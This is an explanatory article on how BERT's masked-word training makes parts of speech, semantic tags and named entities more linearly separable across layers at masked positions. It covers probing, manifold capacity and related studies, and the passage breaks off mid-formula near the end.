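# How masked-word pretraining gives rise to linguistic categories across a language model's layers

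## Masked word prediction, network layers and linguistic categories

A masked language model is a neural network trained to predict words hidden in a passage from the words that remain on both sides. The training data is plain text, without labels for categories such as nouns or names of cities. Yet researchers found that the numbers a trained network computes at the position of a missing word cluster by such categories, and that the clusters become more distinct from one stage of the computation to the next. It isn't obvious why learning to predict words produces these clusters, or whether the network's predictions depend on them.

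### Training on hidden words

The best-known masked language model is BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it at Google on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. Text enters the network as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. In each passage the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random. Take the sample sentence "my dog is hairy", and suppose that the program picks "hairy". One of three things then happens:

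- 80% of the time a special [MASK] token takes the word's place, and the network receives "my dog is [MASK]".
- 10% of the time a random word takes its place, as in "my dog is apple".
- 10% of the time the word stays, and the network receives "my dog is hairy".

In all three cases, the network has to predict "hairy" at the fourth position. Out of every 1,000 tokens, about 120 become [MASK], 15 become random tokens, 15 stay unchanged but still count towards the score, and the other 850 serve only as context.

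The last two options look odd, but they have a purpose. The [MASK] token never turns up in ordinary text, so a network that had only ever made predictions at [MASK] would be poorly prepared for later use. And since any visible word might be a random substitute, the network has to maintain a context-based description of every position. Devlin and colleagues tried other mixtures and found that the choice mattered little when they went on to train the whole network for a new task. It mattered somewhat more when they froze the network and fed its internal vectors to a separate program for finding names: the score fell from 94.9 to 94.0 if training had used [MASK] alone. (The experiments on categories mostly work with frozen vectors too, so this is the relevant comparison, though the effect is small.)

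For each chosen position the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the right one:

loss = −log p(hairy | my dog is [MASK])

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.02 costs 3.91, and certainty costs nothing. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the average loss falls. Notice that only the probability of "hairy" enters the formula. Shifting probability from "of" to "brown" doesn't lower the loss at all, even though "brown" is at least an adjective. Whatever categories the network ends up with, the loss never rewarded them directly. (BERT had a second training task, judging whether one passage follows another, which involves no grammatical labels either.)

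### One vector per position

BERT is a Transformer encoder, a network that keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text and updates every vector at each layer. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, and each vector has 768 numbers. The vector a layer computes for a position is that position's representation at that layer.

The starting vector is the sum of learned vectors for the token, its position in the sequence, and which of two passages it belongs to. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, call this kind of vector "context-agnostic". The vector for "dog" as the second word of a passage is the same whatever the other words are.

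The first half of each layer is attention, which brings in context. The layer computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position, called a query, a key and a value. To update the fourth position, it compares that position's query with the keys of all positions, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. If "dog" gets a weight of 0.6, its value makes up 60% of the mixture. The layer then adds the mixture to the fourth position's vector. BERT's smaller version makes twelve of these mixtures in parallel in every layer, each with its own learned comparisons. The second half of the layer is a small feed-forward network that transforms each vector separately, so a word can affect the vector at another word's position only through attention. From the second layer on, the vectors that attention mixes already contain context.

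In BERT, attention reaches both left and right. This is also why the training program has to hide words in the first place: if the answer were always visible, the network could simply copy it. (Next-word prediction, the rival objective, avoids the problem by cutting off everything to the right.)

At a masked position, the starting vector contains only the [MASK] token and its position in the sequence, so it is the same whether the hidden word is "hairy", "asleep" or "mine". Apart from the faint hint that position gives, anything a later layer's vector reveals about the hidden word must have come from the other words. A visible word's starting vector already identifies the word, and context can only add to that information or overwrite it. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) used both kinds of vector from the same networks. For the masked kind, the researchers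 replaced a word with [MASK] and gave the resulting vector the removed word's label.

### Four ways to label a word

Those labels came from four schemes. The table shows them applied to a sentence that extends an example from *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018).

| Word type | Part of speech | Named entity | Semantic tag |
|---|---|---|---|
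| Sarah | NNP (proper noun) | B-PERSON | PER (person) |
| bought | VBD (past-tense verb) | O | EPS (event, simple past) |
| herself | PRP (personal pronoun) | O | REF (reflexive) |
| a | DT (determiner) | O | DIS (existential) |
| book | NN (singular noun) | O | CON (concept) |
| in | IN (preposition) | O | REL (relation) |
| New | NNP (proper noun) | B-GPE | GPE (geo-political entity), shared with "York" |
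| York | NNP (proper noun) | I-GPE | GPE, shared with "New" |

The word type is the word itself, so all occurrences of "a" form one class. The parts of speech follow the Penn Treebank, an annotated corpus of English that also supplied the sentences for the word classes. The named entities come from another annotated corpus, OntoNotes, where B marks the beginning of a name, I marks its continuation, and O marks every word outside a name. "New" and "York" therefore belong to different classes. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds* kept the 80 most frequent words, the 33 most frequent parts of speech and the 61 most frequent semantic tags.

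Semantic tags are the least familiar of the four. *Semantic Tagging with Deep Residual Networks* (Bjerva, Plank and Bos, 2016) introduced them to help programs translate sentences in several languages into logical formulas. *Towards Universal Semantic Tagging* (Abzianidze and Bos, 2017) revised the set to 73 tags in 13 groups. A semantic tag records what a word contributes to the meaning of its sentence, which often makes finer distinctions than grammar does. "Every", "no" and "some" are all determiners in the Penn Treebank, but they get separate semantic tags for universal quantification, negation and existence. "Herself" is reflexive in "Sarah bought herself a book" but only adds emphasis in "Sarah herself bought a book", so its semantic tag changes while its part of speech stays the same. A comma can also take several tags, depending on whether it works like "and" or "or", or introduces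 an apposition.

Semantic tags are sometimes coarser than part-of-speech tags. "Green" is an adjective in "the plants are dark green" and a noun in "the plants are a dark green", but its semantic tag is colour in both. Adjectives and adverbs can also share a semantic tag. So neither scheme simply subdivides the other's categories, and a network whose vectors separate the categories of one scheme well won't necessarily separate those of the other.

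Bjerva and colleagues tested how well semantic tags can be predicted from the word alone. They gave each word the tag it had most often in the training data, and gave unknown words the most common tag overall. This method was right for 77.39% of the tokens in a small hand-corrected test set and 84.64% in a larger set tagged by a rule-based program. Abzianidze and Bos got 82.18% with the revised tags. The method works better for parts of speech, with 91.95% accuracy on the Penn Treebank according to Belinkov and colleagues.

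These numbers are the baseline for visible words. Reading parts of speech from the vectors of visible words with 90% accuracy is worse than using a lookup table, and it's no evidence that the network derived anything from context. At a masked position, there is no word to look up in the table, at least in the early layers.

### Flat boundaries and linear probes

Linear separability is easiest to see when each word in context is a vector of two numbers, or a point on a plane. If two determiners are at (1, 3) and (2, 4), and two nouns are at (3, 1) and (4, 2), the classes are linearly separable because the line where both coordinates are equal runs between them. The first coordinate minus the second is negative for the determiners and positive for the nouns.

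If the determiners are instead at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the nouns at (0, 1) and (1, 0), the coordinates still determine the category exactly, since equal coordinates mean a determiner. But no straight line separates the determiners from the nouns. Such a line would require a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b that is positive for nouns and zero or negative for determiners. The scores of the two nouns add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores of the two determiners. This sum would have to be positive for the nouns and zero or negative for the determiners, which is impossible.

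With 768 numbers per vector, the line becomes a flat boundary of 767 dimensions. Such a boundary can separate up to 769 points by label, even if the labels are random, unless the points happen to be unluckily aligned. Separating a few hundred examples therefore does not show that the vectors encode those labels. One remedy is to test the boundary on examples that were not used to fit it. Another is to measure manifold capacity, the number of clouds of same-label vectors per dimension that a flat boundary can still separate, keeping each cloud whole, when the clouds are grouped at random.

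A linear probe takes the first route. The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled sentences through it, collects the vectors from one layer, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the vector h:

p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row of weights per label, b holds one offset per label, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With 45 parts of speech and BERT's 768 numbers, A has 34,560 weights and b has 45 offsets. The classifier is tested for accuracy on sentences not used in training, and repeating this at every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth.

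But the probe also learns, and it may learn things that the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every word type a random tag and keeping that tag for all of its occurrences. The tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. On vectors from ELMo, a network older than BERT, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with one hidden layer, which can draw curved boundaries, reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer's benefit was almost entirely in memorising tags, which is a fair argument for keeping probes linear.

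Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on a linguistic task minus its accuracy on a control task, in which each word is given a random label. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. ELMo's first layer had higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4), likely because words were easier to identify from the first layer.

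Masking only partly solves this problem. The network never receives the masked word, so a probe can't simply recognise it. But once the network has more or less inferred the word, a probe could in principle look up its category, just as it would for a visible word.

### Present, readable and used

Three different claims about a category in a layer are easily confused. The weakest is that the information is present, meaning that some method can predict the category better with the layer's vector than without it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If only presence matters, the most powerful probe gives the best estimate, as Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020.

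All the vectors in a layer, taken together, cannot contain more information about a category than the input did, because the input determines everything the layer computes. But the vector at a single position can gain information with depth, as Voita and colleagues point out, because it draws on the vectors at other positions. This is how information about a category grows at a masked position.

A stronger claim is that the information is linearly readable, meaning that a flat boundary is enough to separate the categories. In the second arrangement of determiners and nouns above, the category was present but not linearly readable. Readability also depends on how people define the categories. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black piece or white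 piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99%. They conclude that such a claim means little unless one names the model, the layer, the category and the data.

The strongest claim is that the network uses the information, so that its predictions would change if the information did. No probe can establish this, however accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions that a vector can still contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. In an experiment, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' vectors.

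Testing whether a network uses a category requires an intervention, which Lee and colleagues define as altering the representation, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the output changes as the altered category implies. In "Sarah bought herself a [MASK]", for instance, one could make the vector at the masked position look like a verb's and see whether the network stops predicting nouns. Interventions of this kind have given mixed results so far, and Belinkov contrasts two. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's vectors for singular and plural, and the model then did better on examples designed to test subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's vectors and found that removing a property can do little damage to word prediction even when a probe reads that property very well.

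## How separable word categories become at masked positions in BERT

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) first measured this effect. The researchers hid words from BERT and four other networks, collected the vectors at the hidden words' positions, and found that flat boundaries could separate the words' categories more and more easily from layer to layer. They measured this with manifold capacity, which physicists and neuroscientists had developed to study how brains recognise objects. Capacity measures how easily a linear classifier can read the categories, not whether the network uses them, though the researchers suggested that it does.

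### From points to clouds

Capacity starts from an old question about points. Scatter P points at random in N dimensions and toss a coin for each one to decide whether it is red or blue. How likely is it that a flat boundary can separate the red points from the blue ones? Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, begin with an answer that Thomas Cover published in 1965. If the boundary passes through the origin and the points aren't unluckily aligned, then

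number of separable colourings = 2 × the sum of (P − 1 choose k) for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

out of 2^P colourings in total. For four points on a plane this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 colourings out of 16. The answer is exactly half whenever P is twice N, and in high dimensions the change around that ratio is abrupt. In 100 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 150 points under more than 99.99% of colourings, 200 points under half of them, and 250 points under fewer than one in a thousand. This limit of two points per dimension is the capacity of the perceptron, the simplest linear classifier. (For BERT's 768 dimensions that makes about 1,536 points under a typical colouring, roughly twice as many as a boundary can separate under every colouring.)

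Manifold capacity replaces the points with clouds. There is now one coin toss per cloud, so all the determiners land on the same side. Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2020), in *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, call the ratio P/N the load, where P is now the number of clouds. At a low load nearly every random grouping is separable, and at a high load almost none is. The capacity is the critical load in between, where a flat boundary can separate half of the groupings:

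α = P / N_c

N_c is the number of dimensions at which that happens. For the same clouds, a smaller N_c means a higher capacity. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes capacity as "packability".

Chung and colleagues calculate the capacity at two extremes. If every cloud shrinks to a point, the capacity is 2, as before. If every cloud fills a whole flat region of D dimensions, the capacity is 2/(1 + 2D), or about 0.095 for D = 10. The boundary can't cross such a region without splitting it, so it has to run parallel to all D directions. Each cloud therefore uses up D dimensions on top of the half dimension that a point needs. Real clouds fall between these extremes.

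The direct way to find N_c is a bisection search. With 33 clouds of BERT vectors, one for each part of speech, the search starts by projecting all the vectors onto 384 random directions. It then assigns each cloud at random to one of two groups and checks whether a flat boundary separates the groups. Stephenson and colleagues repeat this check for 101 random groupings. If more than half of them are separable, the search next tries 192 dimensions; if fewer are, it tries 576. It keeps halving the interval until about half of the groupings are separable. If that happened at 330 dimensions, the capacity would be 33/330 = 0.1.

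Measuring capacity differs from training a linear probe in several ways. The groupings used to measure capacity have no linguistic meaning, so one might put determiners, past-tense verbs and commas on one side and everything else on the other. A probe that picks out only determiners has an easier task, at least for points, because a flat boundary can separate far more random points per dimension when one label is rare. For clouds, Chung and colleagues found that rarity helps only if the clouds are small enough. A probe can also score well despite some errors, whereas a single stray point makes a grouping inseparable. However, a probe is tested on new sentences, while capacity describes only the vectors used to compute it. Capacity therefore needs a baseline for how well a flat boundary can separate those vectors when the labels are meaningless.

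### The floor

Suppose that the M vectors in each cloud have nothing in common except their label. The boundary then faces P × M unrelated points, and by Cover's result it can typically separate 2N of them. Setting PM = 2N gives

floor = P/N = 2/M

The floor is 0.04 with 50 samples per cloud and 0.1 with 20, regardless of the number of clouds. A capacity of 0.1 would therefore be two and a half times the floor with 50 samples but no evidence of structure with 20, so Stephenson and colleagues divide their capacities by the floor before comparing datasets. In one of their speech networks, word clouds with 20 samples each reached 1.4 times the floor, or about 0.14.

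At the floor capacity of 0.04, 33 clouds of 50 vectors would need 33/0.04 = 825 dimensions and 80 clouds would need 2,000, but BERT has only 768. A bisection search restricted to BERT's own dimensions would find no answer in such cases, because most groupings would still be inseparable with all 768 in use. The lowest capacity it could measure for 80 clouds is 80/768, or about 0.10. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds* instead uses a theoretical estimate, which derives the capacity from the shape of the clouds and can go lower.

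### Radius, dimension and correlation

The estimate comes from a mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces the effect of all the other clouds on a given cloud with an average. Chung and colleagues showed that, for the purpose of separating them, one can often treat clouds of complicated shape as if they were balls with a suitable radius R and dimension D. The capacity then follows from

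1/α ≈ ∫ (R√D − t)² / (1 + R²) · φ(t) dt, from t = −∞ to t = R√D

where φ is the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. With R = 0 the integral is 1/2 and the capacity is 2, as it should be for points. A few other values give a sense of the scale:

| Radius R | Dimension D | Capacity α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.57 |

Starting from the first row, halving the dimension or halving the radius roughly doubles the capacity, and doing both roughly triples it.

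R is the size of a cloud divided by the distance from its centre to the mean of all the data. R can therefore fall just because a cloud moves away from that mean. Scaling every vector in a layer by the same factor doesn't change R, which makes it easier to compare layers, whose vectors may have very different lengths.

A cloud's radius and dimension are both defined through anchor points, so they differ somewhat from the everyday meanings of those words. For a given arrangement of the other clouds, a cloud's anchor point is a weighted mixture of the points in it that constrain the best boundary. If the other clouds move, different points constrain the boundary and the anchor point moves too. The radius is the distance from the centre to the anchor point, averaged over many arrangements, and the dimension reflects how many directions the anchor point moves in. With 50 samples, the dimension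 can't exceed 50. A part of the cloud that rarely constrains a boundary contributes little to either number, even if it accounts for much of the cloud's ordinary variance.

The third quantity is the correlation between the centres of the clouds. The formula assumes that clouds have random positions and orientations, which is surely untrue of linguistic categories. If the clouds of singular and plural nouns have nearly the same centre, half of all groupings are difficult because they put these two clouds on opposite sides. Stephenson and colleagues therefore find the directions that the centres share, remove them from the data, and compute the radius and dimension from what remains. They report the average correlation between centres separately. The correction seems large, but the resulting capacity agreed closely with the one from the bisection search for clouds of words, speakers, phonemes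 and parts of speech.

### Hiding words from BERT

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds* mainly studied bert-base-cased, the case-sensitive version of the smaller BERT. It also examined four other networks, including RoBERTa and GPT. It added dependency depth to the four kinds of label described above. Dependency depth is the number of grammatical links between a word and the root of its sentence. In "Sarah bought a book", "bought" is the root and has depth 0, "book" depends on "bought" and has depth 1, and "a" depends on "book" and has depth 2.

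For each label, they took 50 samples and kept the vector at the masked position from every layer. With 33 part-of-speech labels, this gives 1,650 vectors per layer. They repeated the measurement five times.

Each vector is labelled by the hidden word, even when words from other categories would fit the context. Suppose the original sentence was "Sarah bought herself a book" and the network receives "Sarah bought [MASK] a book". The context strongly suggests a pronoun or a name, and "him", "herself" and "John" would all fit. Because the hidden word was "herself", the vector belongs to the cloud of personal pronouns, even if the network's top prediction is "John". No network could sort such cases correctly every time, because the input doesn't contain the answer. The text therefore limits capacity at masked positions, as does the network, and even an ideal predictor would fall short of the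 maximum capacity.

### Capacity rises with depth

At masked positions in BERT, capacity rose with depth for words, parts of speech, semantic tags and named entities. The increases relative to the first layer were of similar size for all four. The clouds' radius, their dimension and the correlation between their centres all shrank along the way, so the higher capacity has no single geometric cause: the clouds became more compact, varied in fewer relevant directions, and spread out around the origin. (A paragraph on words in the paper's supplement has the trends for masked and visible words the wrong way round, in conflict with the main text and the figures.)

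The capacity for words should rise, because training more or less requires it. BERT computes its output probabilities from the last layer's vector with one small transformation followed by a linear readout, so a network that predicts hidden words well must produce vectors that a nearly linear method can separate by word.

The rise for categories is more interesting, but it isn't independent of the rise for words. Every grouping of parts of speech is also a grouping of words, apart from words such as "book" that belong to more than one class. If a flat boundary could separate the words under every possible grouping, it could also separate the parts of speech, even if the network hadn't arranged anything by part of speech. Flat boundaries fall well short of separating every random grouping of words, and the cloud for a large class such as singular nouns contains many words outside the 80 most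 frequent. Still, similar increases for words and categories could occur either because the network works out the category as a step towards the word, or because working out the word makes the category separable as a by-product.

Dependency depth did not follow the pattern, so later layers don't make every linguistic labelling more separable. A plausible reason is that depth is a poor guide to the missing word. Determiners, adjectives and nouns can all be two links from the root, and almost any kind of word can be deeper in a long sentence. BERT's vectors are still sensitive to the arrangement of the sentence. In *Structure and geometry in sequence-processing neural networks*, a master's thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, Del Río Fernández (2020) swapped pairs of words in a way that disturbed the grammatical tree, and compared BERT's vectors before and after. The further apart the swapped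 words were, the less similar the vectors became.

In the thesis, Del Río Fernández ran the capacity analysis on words, parts of speech, semantic tags, tree depth and the categories of another grammatical scheme, then trained linear probes as earlier work had done. The probes showed the same trends as capacity, so the rise in the main result is unlikely to come from some peculiarity of the mean-field estimate. However, both analyses come from the same group, so this isn't an independent replication.

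### What the ratios hide

The paper plots capacity relative to its value in the first layer. This makes it easy to put several kinds of label on one chart, but it hides the absolute values. At masked positions, the first-layer value is unusual because only one layer of attention has brought in any context, so there is no reason to expect much cloud structure. Capacity there should be close to 0.04 for both words and categories.

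Dividing capacity by its first-layer value can make very different changes look the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capacity rises from 0.042 to 0.063 in one case and from 0.20 to 0.30 in another. The ratio is 1.5 in both. In the first case, the clouds begin with almost no structure, and the part of the capacity above the floor grows more than tenfold, from 0.002 to 0.023. In the second, the clouds are well separated from the start, and the part above the floor grows by about 60%.

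Comparing masked words with masked categories is fairly safe, since both have the same floor and begin near it. Comparisons with visible words are more likely to mislead. A visible word's vector identifies the word from the beginning, and in the same study the capacity for visible words falls with depth. If one relative curve rises from 1 and the other falls from 1, the masked vectors seem to overtake the visible ones, but they may still have a lower capacity in the last layer because they started much lower. Determining which is higher there requires the absolute capacities.

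A "masked" curve for GPT doesn't describe a network filling in a blank, whatever stands in for the hidden word. GPT was trained to predict the next word, so its training included no [MASK] token, and its vector at a hidden word's position can't draw on anything to the right. It also predicts each word one position earlier, so at the word's own position it is already predicting the following word. Evidence about masked prediction therefore has to come from BERT and other networks trained to predict masked words, such as RoBERTa.

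### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

The rise in capacity depends on the real categories, and not just on the overall shape of the data. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the vectors, capacity was at its floor. Shuffling keeps the vectors and the size of each cloud the same and destroys only the link between a vector and its category. This control matters because vectors also change in other ways from layer to layer. If they spread out into more dimensions, for example, flat boundaries could separate them more easily under any labels.

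The second control used an untrained network, where capacity fell with depth, so BERT learned the rise. This control rules out the architecture as the explanation, since a Transformer with random weights still mixes context into every position, and context alone might be enough to sort hidden words by category.

Stephenson and colleagues had found a similar pattern in speech recognition. Random weights did not separate words there either, and they made the centres of the clouds more correlated from layer to layer, which is one way an untrained network can lose separability. After training, the network Deep Speech 2 separated words, phonemes and even parts of speech better in its later layers, although it had learned only to transcribe recordings letter by letter and had been given none of these labels.

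Their experiments also included a control for the training task. They trained one architecture twice, once to recognise words and once to recognise speakers. In each network, capacity rose only for the type of category it was trained to recognise. In the word network, speakers even became harder to separate than before training. Which categories become separable therefore depends on the task. The two controls for BERT, shuffled labels and random weights, show that its training matters, but they do not show whether filling in hidden words matters in particular or whether any training on large amounts of text would have had the same effect.

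### A conjecture about use

The paper tentatively suggests that a network trained only to predict words makes categories more separable because the category information "is used to predict the masked words". If the network can identify a missing word as a past-tense verb, it can lower the probability of thousands of other tokens at once, so it would make sense for this information to become more accessible closer to the output. The speech results also fit the idea that networks separate what their task requires and discard the rest.

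This explanation remains a conjecture because the experiment contains no intervention. The capacity curves could look the same if the category merely came along with the word, and there are other candidate explanations for the rise. Capacity also measures what an ideal flat boundary could extract, and BERT's later layers may not extract it. The next layer applies its own learned weights, which need not align with any boundary that separates the categories.

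### Later uses of capacity on language models

Researchers have since applied capacity analysis to much larger networks, mostly ones that generate text from left to right. These newer studies focus less on parts of speech and more on how the clouds change with the prompt or over the course of a long answer. Two of them are relevant here because they compare capacity with other evidence about what a network can do.

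In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied how a prompt changes a network's vectors for the sentences it has to classify. They used another language model to generate sentences with a known sentiment, topic and intent, with five categories for each. The network then classified each sentence by sentiment, such as joy or fear. Some prompts described the task in words, and others gave only solved examples.

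With five or fewer examples, the networks were less accurate than with the description, yet the sentiments had a higher capacity at the last token, where the network produces its answer. Depending on which five examples the prompt contained, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60%, while the capacity in the final layer hardly changed. Even the least accurate runs had clearly higher capacity than the run with the description. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that accuracy was low because the network's output weights did not line up with the categories, even though the categories were separable.

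They found the same when they swapped the category names in the examples, so that joyful sentences were labeled "Anger". The network's answers became poor whether judged by the correct labels or the swapped ones, but the capacity stayed about as high as with the correct names. This is a warning for the conjecture about BERT, because a network can have well-separated categories in its last layer and still fail to turn them into the right words.

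Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tracked how capacity changes over time rather than across layers. Their main network, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, evaluated nested logical expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)" one step at a time, writing down each intermediate result. It got every step right in 98% of 256 expressions with 31 steps each. The researchers took the network's vectors at fixed points in the written solution, grouped them by whether a given step came out true or false, and computed the capacity of the two groups.

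(They define capacity a little differently. There are only two clouds and the grouping is fixed, so they calculate the smallest number of random dimensions, N*, in which the true and false cases are separable, and the capacity is 2/N*. For 256 unstructured vectors, half of them true, N* would be about 128 and the capacity about 0.016, which agrees with the floor of 2/M for clouds of 128.)

Capacity for a step rose shortly before the network wrote down the result, then fell quickly. It rose again, less strongly, when a later step required that result. This second rise also occurred when the researchers made the network write asterisks in place of the values it was combining, so it wasn't just preparation for writing those values down. They saw similar rises and falls in a task about applicants' eligibility written in ordinary prose, and in two other families of models.

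For two steps after a result, linear probes could still read it with more than 90% accuracy, even though its capacity had dropped almost to the baseline. Chun and colleagues take this to mean that the network retains the result but no longer holds it ready for computation. That may be right, but some of the gap could come from how the two measures work. A probe can use thousands of dimensions, and one with 90% accuracy still gets a tenth of the cases wrong. Capacity is high only if a small random selection of dimensions contains a boundary that gets every case right. A few stray vectors could therefore lower the capacity considerably while barely affecting the probe's accuracy.

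The same caution applies to the rise in BERT. Higher capacity at a masked position doesn't by itself show whether the network has extracted more information about the category from the context or packed the information it already had more tightly.

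## What happens to the same categories when the word is visible

At the positions of visible words, capacity mostly falls with depth. For *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, the researchers also ran sentences through BERT with nothing hidden and measured how well flat boundaries could separate the same words and categories. Words were easiest to separate at the start and became much harder through the layers. Parts of speech and semantic tags showed a smaller decline, and named entities hardly changed. This seemed to contradict earlier probing studies, in which linear classifiers identified these categories more accurately from later layers than from the first.

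### How context blurs a visible word

Before the first layer, all 50 samples of "market" contain the same token vector, so the cloud is tight and word capacity is at its peak. The samples come from different sentences, so attention adds something different to each and they drift apart. With depth, the word clouds grew in radius and dimension and their centres became more correlated, the reverse of what happened at masked positions.

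For a category such as past-tense verbs, context has two opposing effects. It enlarges the cloud by scattering the vectors of each verb, but it also tightens the cloud by adding evidence that these words are past-tense verbs. A cloud for a single word is scattered in the same way but tightened very little. This would explain why capacity fell by about 0.6 for words and only 0.06 for semantic tags. For named entities, the two effects roughly cancelled out. The radius shrank, the dimension and the correlation between centres grew, and capacity stayed flat. Parts of speech declined more than named entities, perhaps because a word by itself is already strong evidence of its part of speech, which leaves less for context to add.

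Even so, visible words had a higher capacity overall than masked ones. In the other four networks, capacity also fell steeply for words and gradually for parts of speech. In an untrained BERT, the capacity for visible words did not change across the layers, so the fall results from training, as does the rise at masked positions.

Newer probing studies also find that a visible word's identity becomes harder to read in deeper layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 networks to read a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense. For English, linear probes read the base form with 80–100% accuracy in early layers and did worse with depth, most of all in BERT and similar encoders. Accuracy for inflection stayed near 90–100% throughout. There are far more base forms than inflections, so part of the gap may reflect a harder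 task. The decline also isn't always steady. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, studied recent networks such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and found that the input token was hardest to read around the middle layers, became somewhat easier later, and then grew harder again near the end.

### Words with several parts of speech

Context should help most with words that can be several parts of speech. The capacity study used 25 such words, each with at least three tags in the Penn Treebank. "Back" can be a particle, an adverb, an adjective or a noun, and "cut" can be a noun, a base-form verb, a past-tense verb or a past participle. With every word visible, part-of-speech capacity fell with depth for a random sample of words but rose for these ambiguous ones. Their clouds also shrank in radius and dimension, and the clouds' centres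 became less correlated.

Plots of the vectors along their directions of greatest variation show how this happens. In the first layer, each word has its own cluster, where its uses as different parts of speech lie close together. In later layers, the clusters grow and these uses separate within each cluster.

In this respect an ambiguous visible word resembles a masked one. The starting vector for "cut" is identical for the noun and the verb if both stand at the same position, so only the surrounding words can tell them apart. The opposite trends for masked and visible words therefore depend partly on how much the input gives away, and less on whether the network handles the two kinds of position differently. (The 25 words cover only 13 of the 33 parts of speech, and "half" is the only determiner and the only predeterminer among them, so this is a fairly narrow sample.)

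The separation was strongest in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that the last layers prepare to predict the word itself, which would make the representations of the different uses of "cut" more similar again, since they all share one output token. BERT's training could encourage this at visible positions, because a few of the words it has to predict are left in place, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

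### Open and closed classes

Closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, contain few words. Some Penn Treebank tags cover only one, such as the tag for "to" and the tag for the "there" of "there is". The clouds for such tags are in effect word clouds and, as expected, behaved as such. Their radius and dimension grew with depth, and they became harder to separate. Open classes, such as nouns and verbs, were tangled from the start and changed little.

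To compare individual classes, the researchers split the overall capacity α into contributions α_μ, one for each cloud μ:

1/α = average of 1/α_μ over all clouds

Capacity is the harmonic mean of the clouds' contributions, so clouds that are hard to separate weigh more. Two clouds with contributions of 0.3 and 0.1 give a capacity of 0.15, rather than the ordinary average of 0.2. The contribution of closed classes fell considerably with depth, while that of open classes hardly changed.

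The division into open and closed classes is rough. The researchers counted cardinal numbers as closed, and foreign words appear in both lists. But they also compared how much each class changed between the first and last layers with the number of different words it contains, which doesn't depend on the division. Among both parts of speech and semantic tags, classes with more words tended to keep more of their capacity, and their radius and dimension grew less. Context therefore seems to compensate best for the scattering of individual words when a class contains many of them.

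### What probes had found in 2019

A year before the capacity study, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, had trained linear probes on every layer of BERT. These are some of their scores for visible words in the smaller version, where layer 0 is the starting vector:

| Layer | Part of speech | Semantic tag | Named entity |
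|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.99 | 82.25 | 53.50 |
| 1 | 93.80 | 88.89 | 66.94 |
| 6 | 96.95 | 93.72 | 80.81 |
| 9 | 96.68 | 93.18 | 82.71 |
| 12 | 96.09 | 92.34 | 80.64 |

At layer 0, the probe is about as accurate as a table of each word's most frequent tag, as expected, because the vectors don't yet include context. By layer 6, its error rate on parts of speech has dropped from 10% to 3%. The probe improves most on named entities because their layer 0 vectors contain the least information about their category.

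Much of the gain in accuracy comes in the first few layers, and all three scores fall towards the end. In the larger, 24-layer BERT, part-of-speech accuracy peaked at 96.73% in the middle and ended at 92.60%. Liu and colleagues suspected that layers close to the output specialise in predicting words and so become less useful for other tasks. They tested this on variants of ELMo by training a new word-prediction readout on each layer. Layers that were better for predicting words tended to be worse for the probing tasks. This fits the result for ambiguous words, where separation also peaked in the middle.

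Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked where in the larger BERT different kinds of linguistic information become available. They trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement from adding layer ℓ, then

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, for ℓ = 1, 2, …

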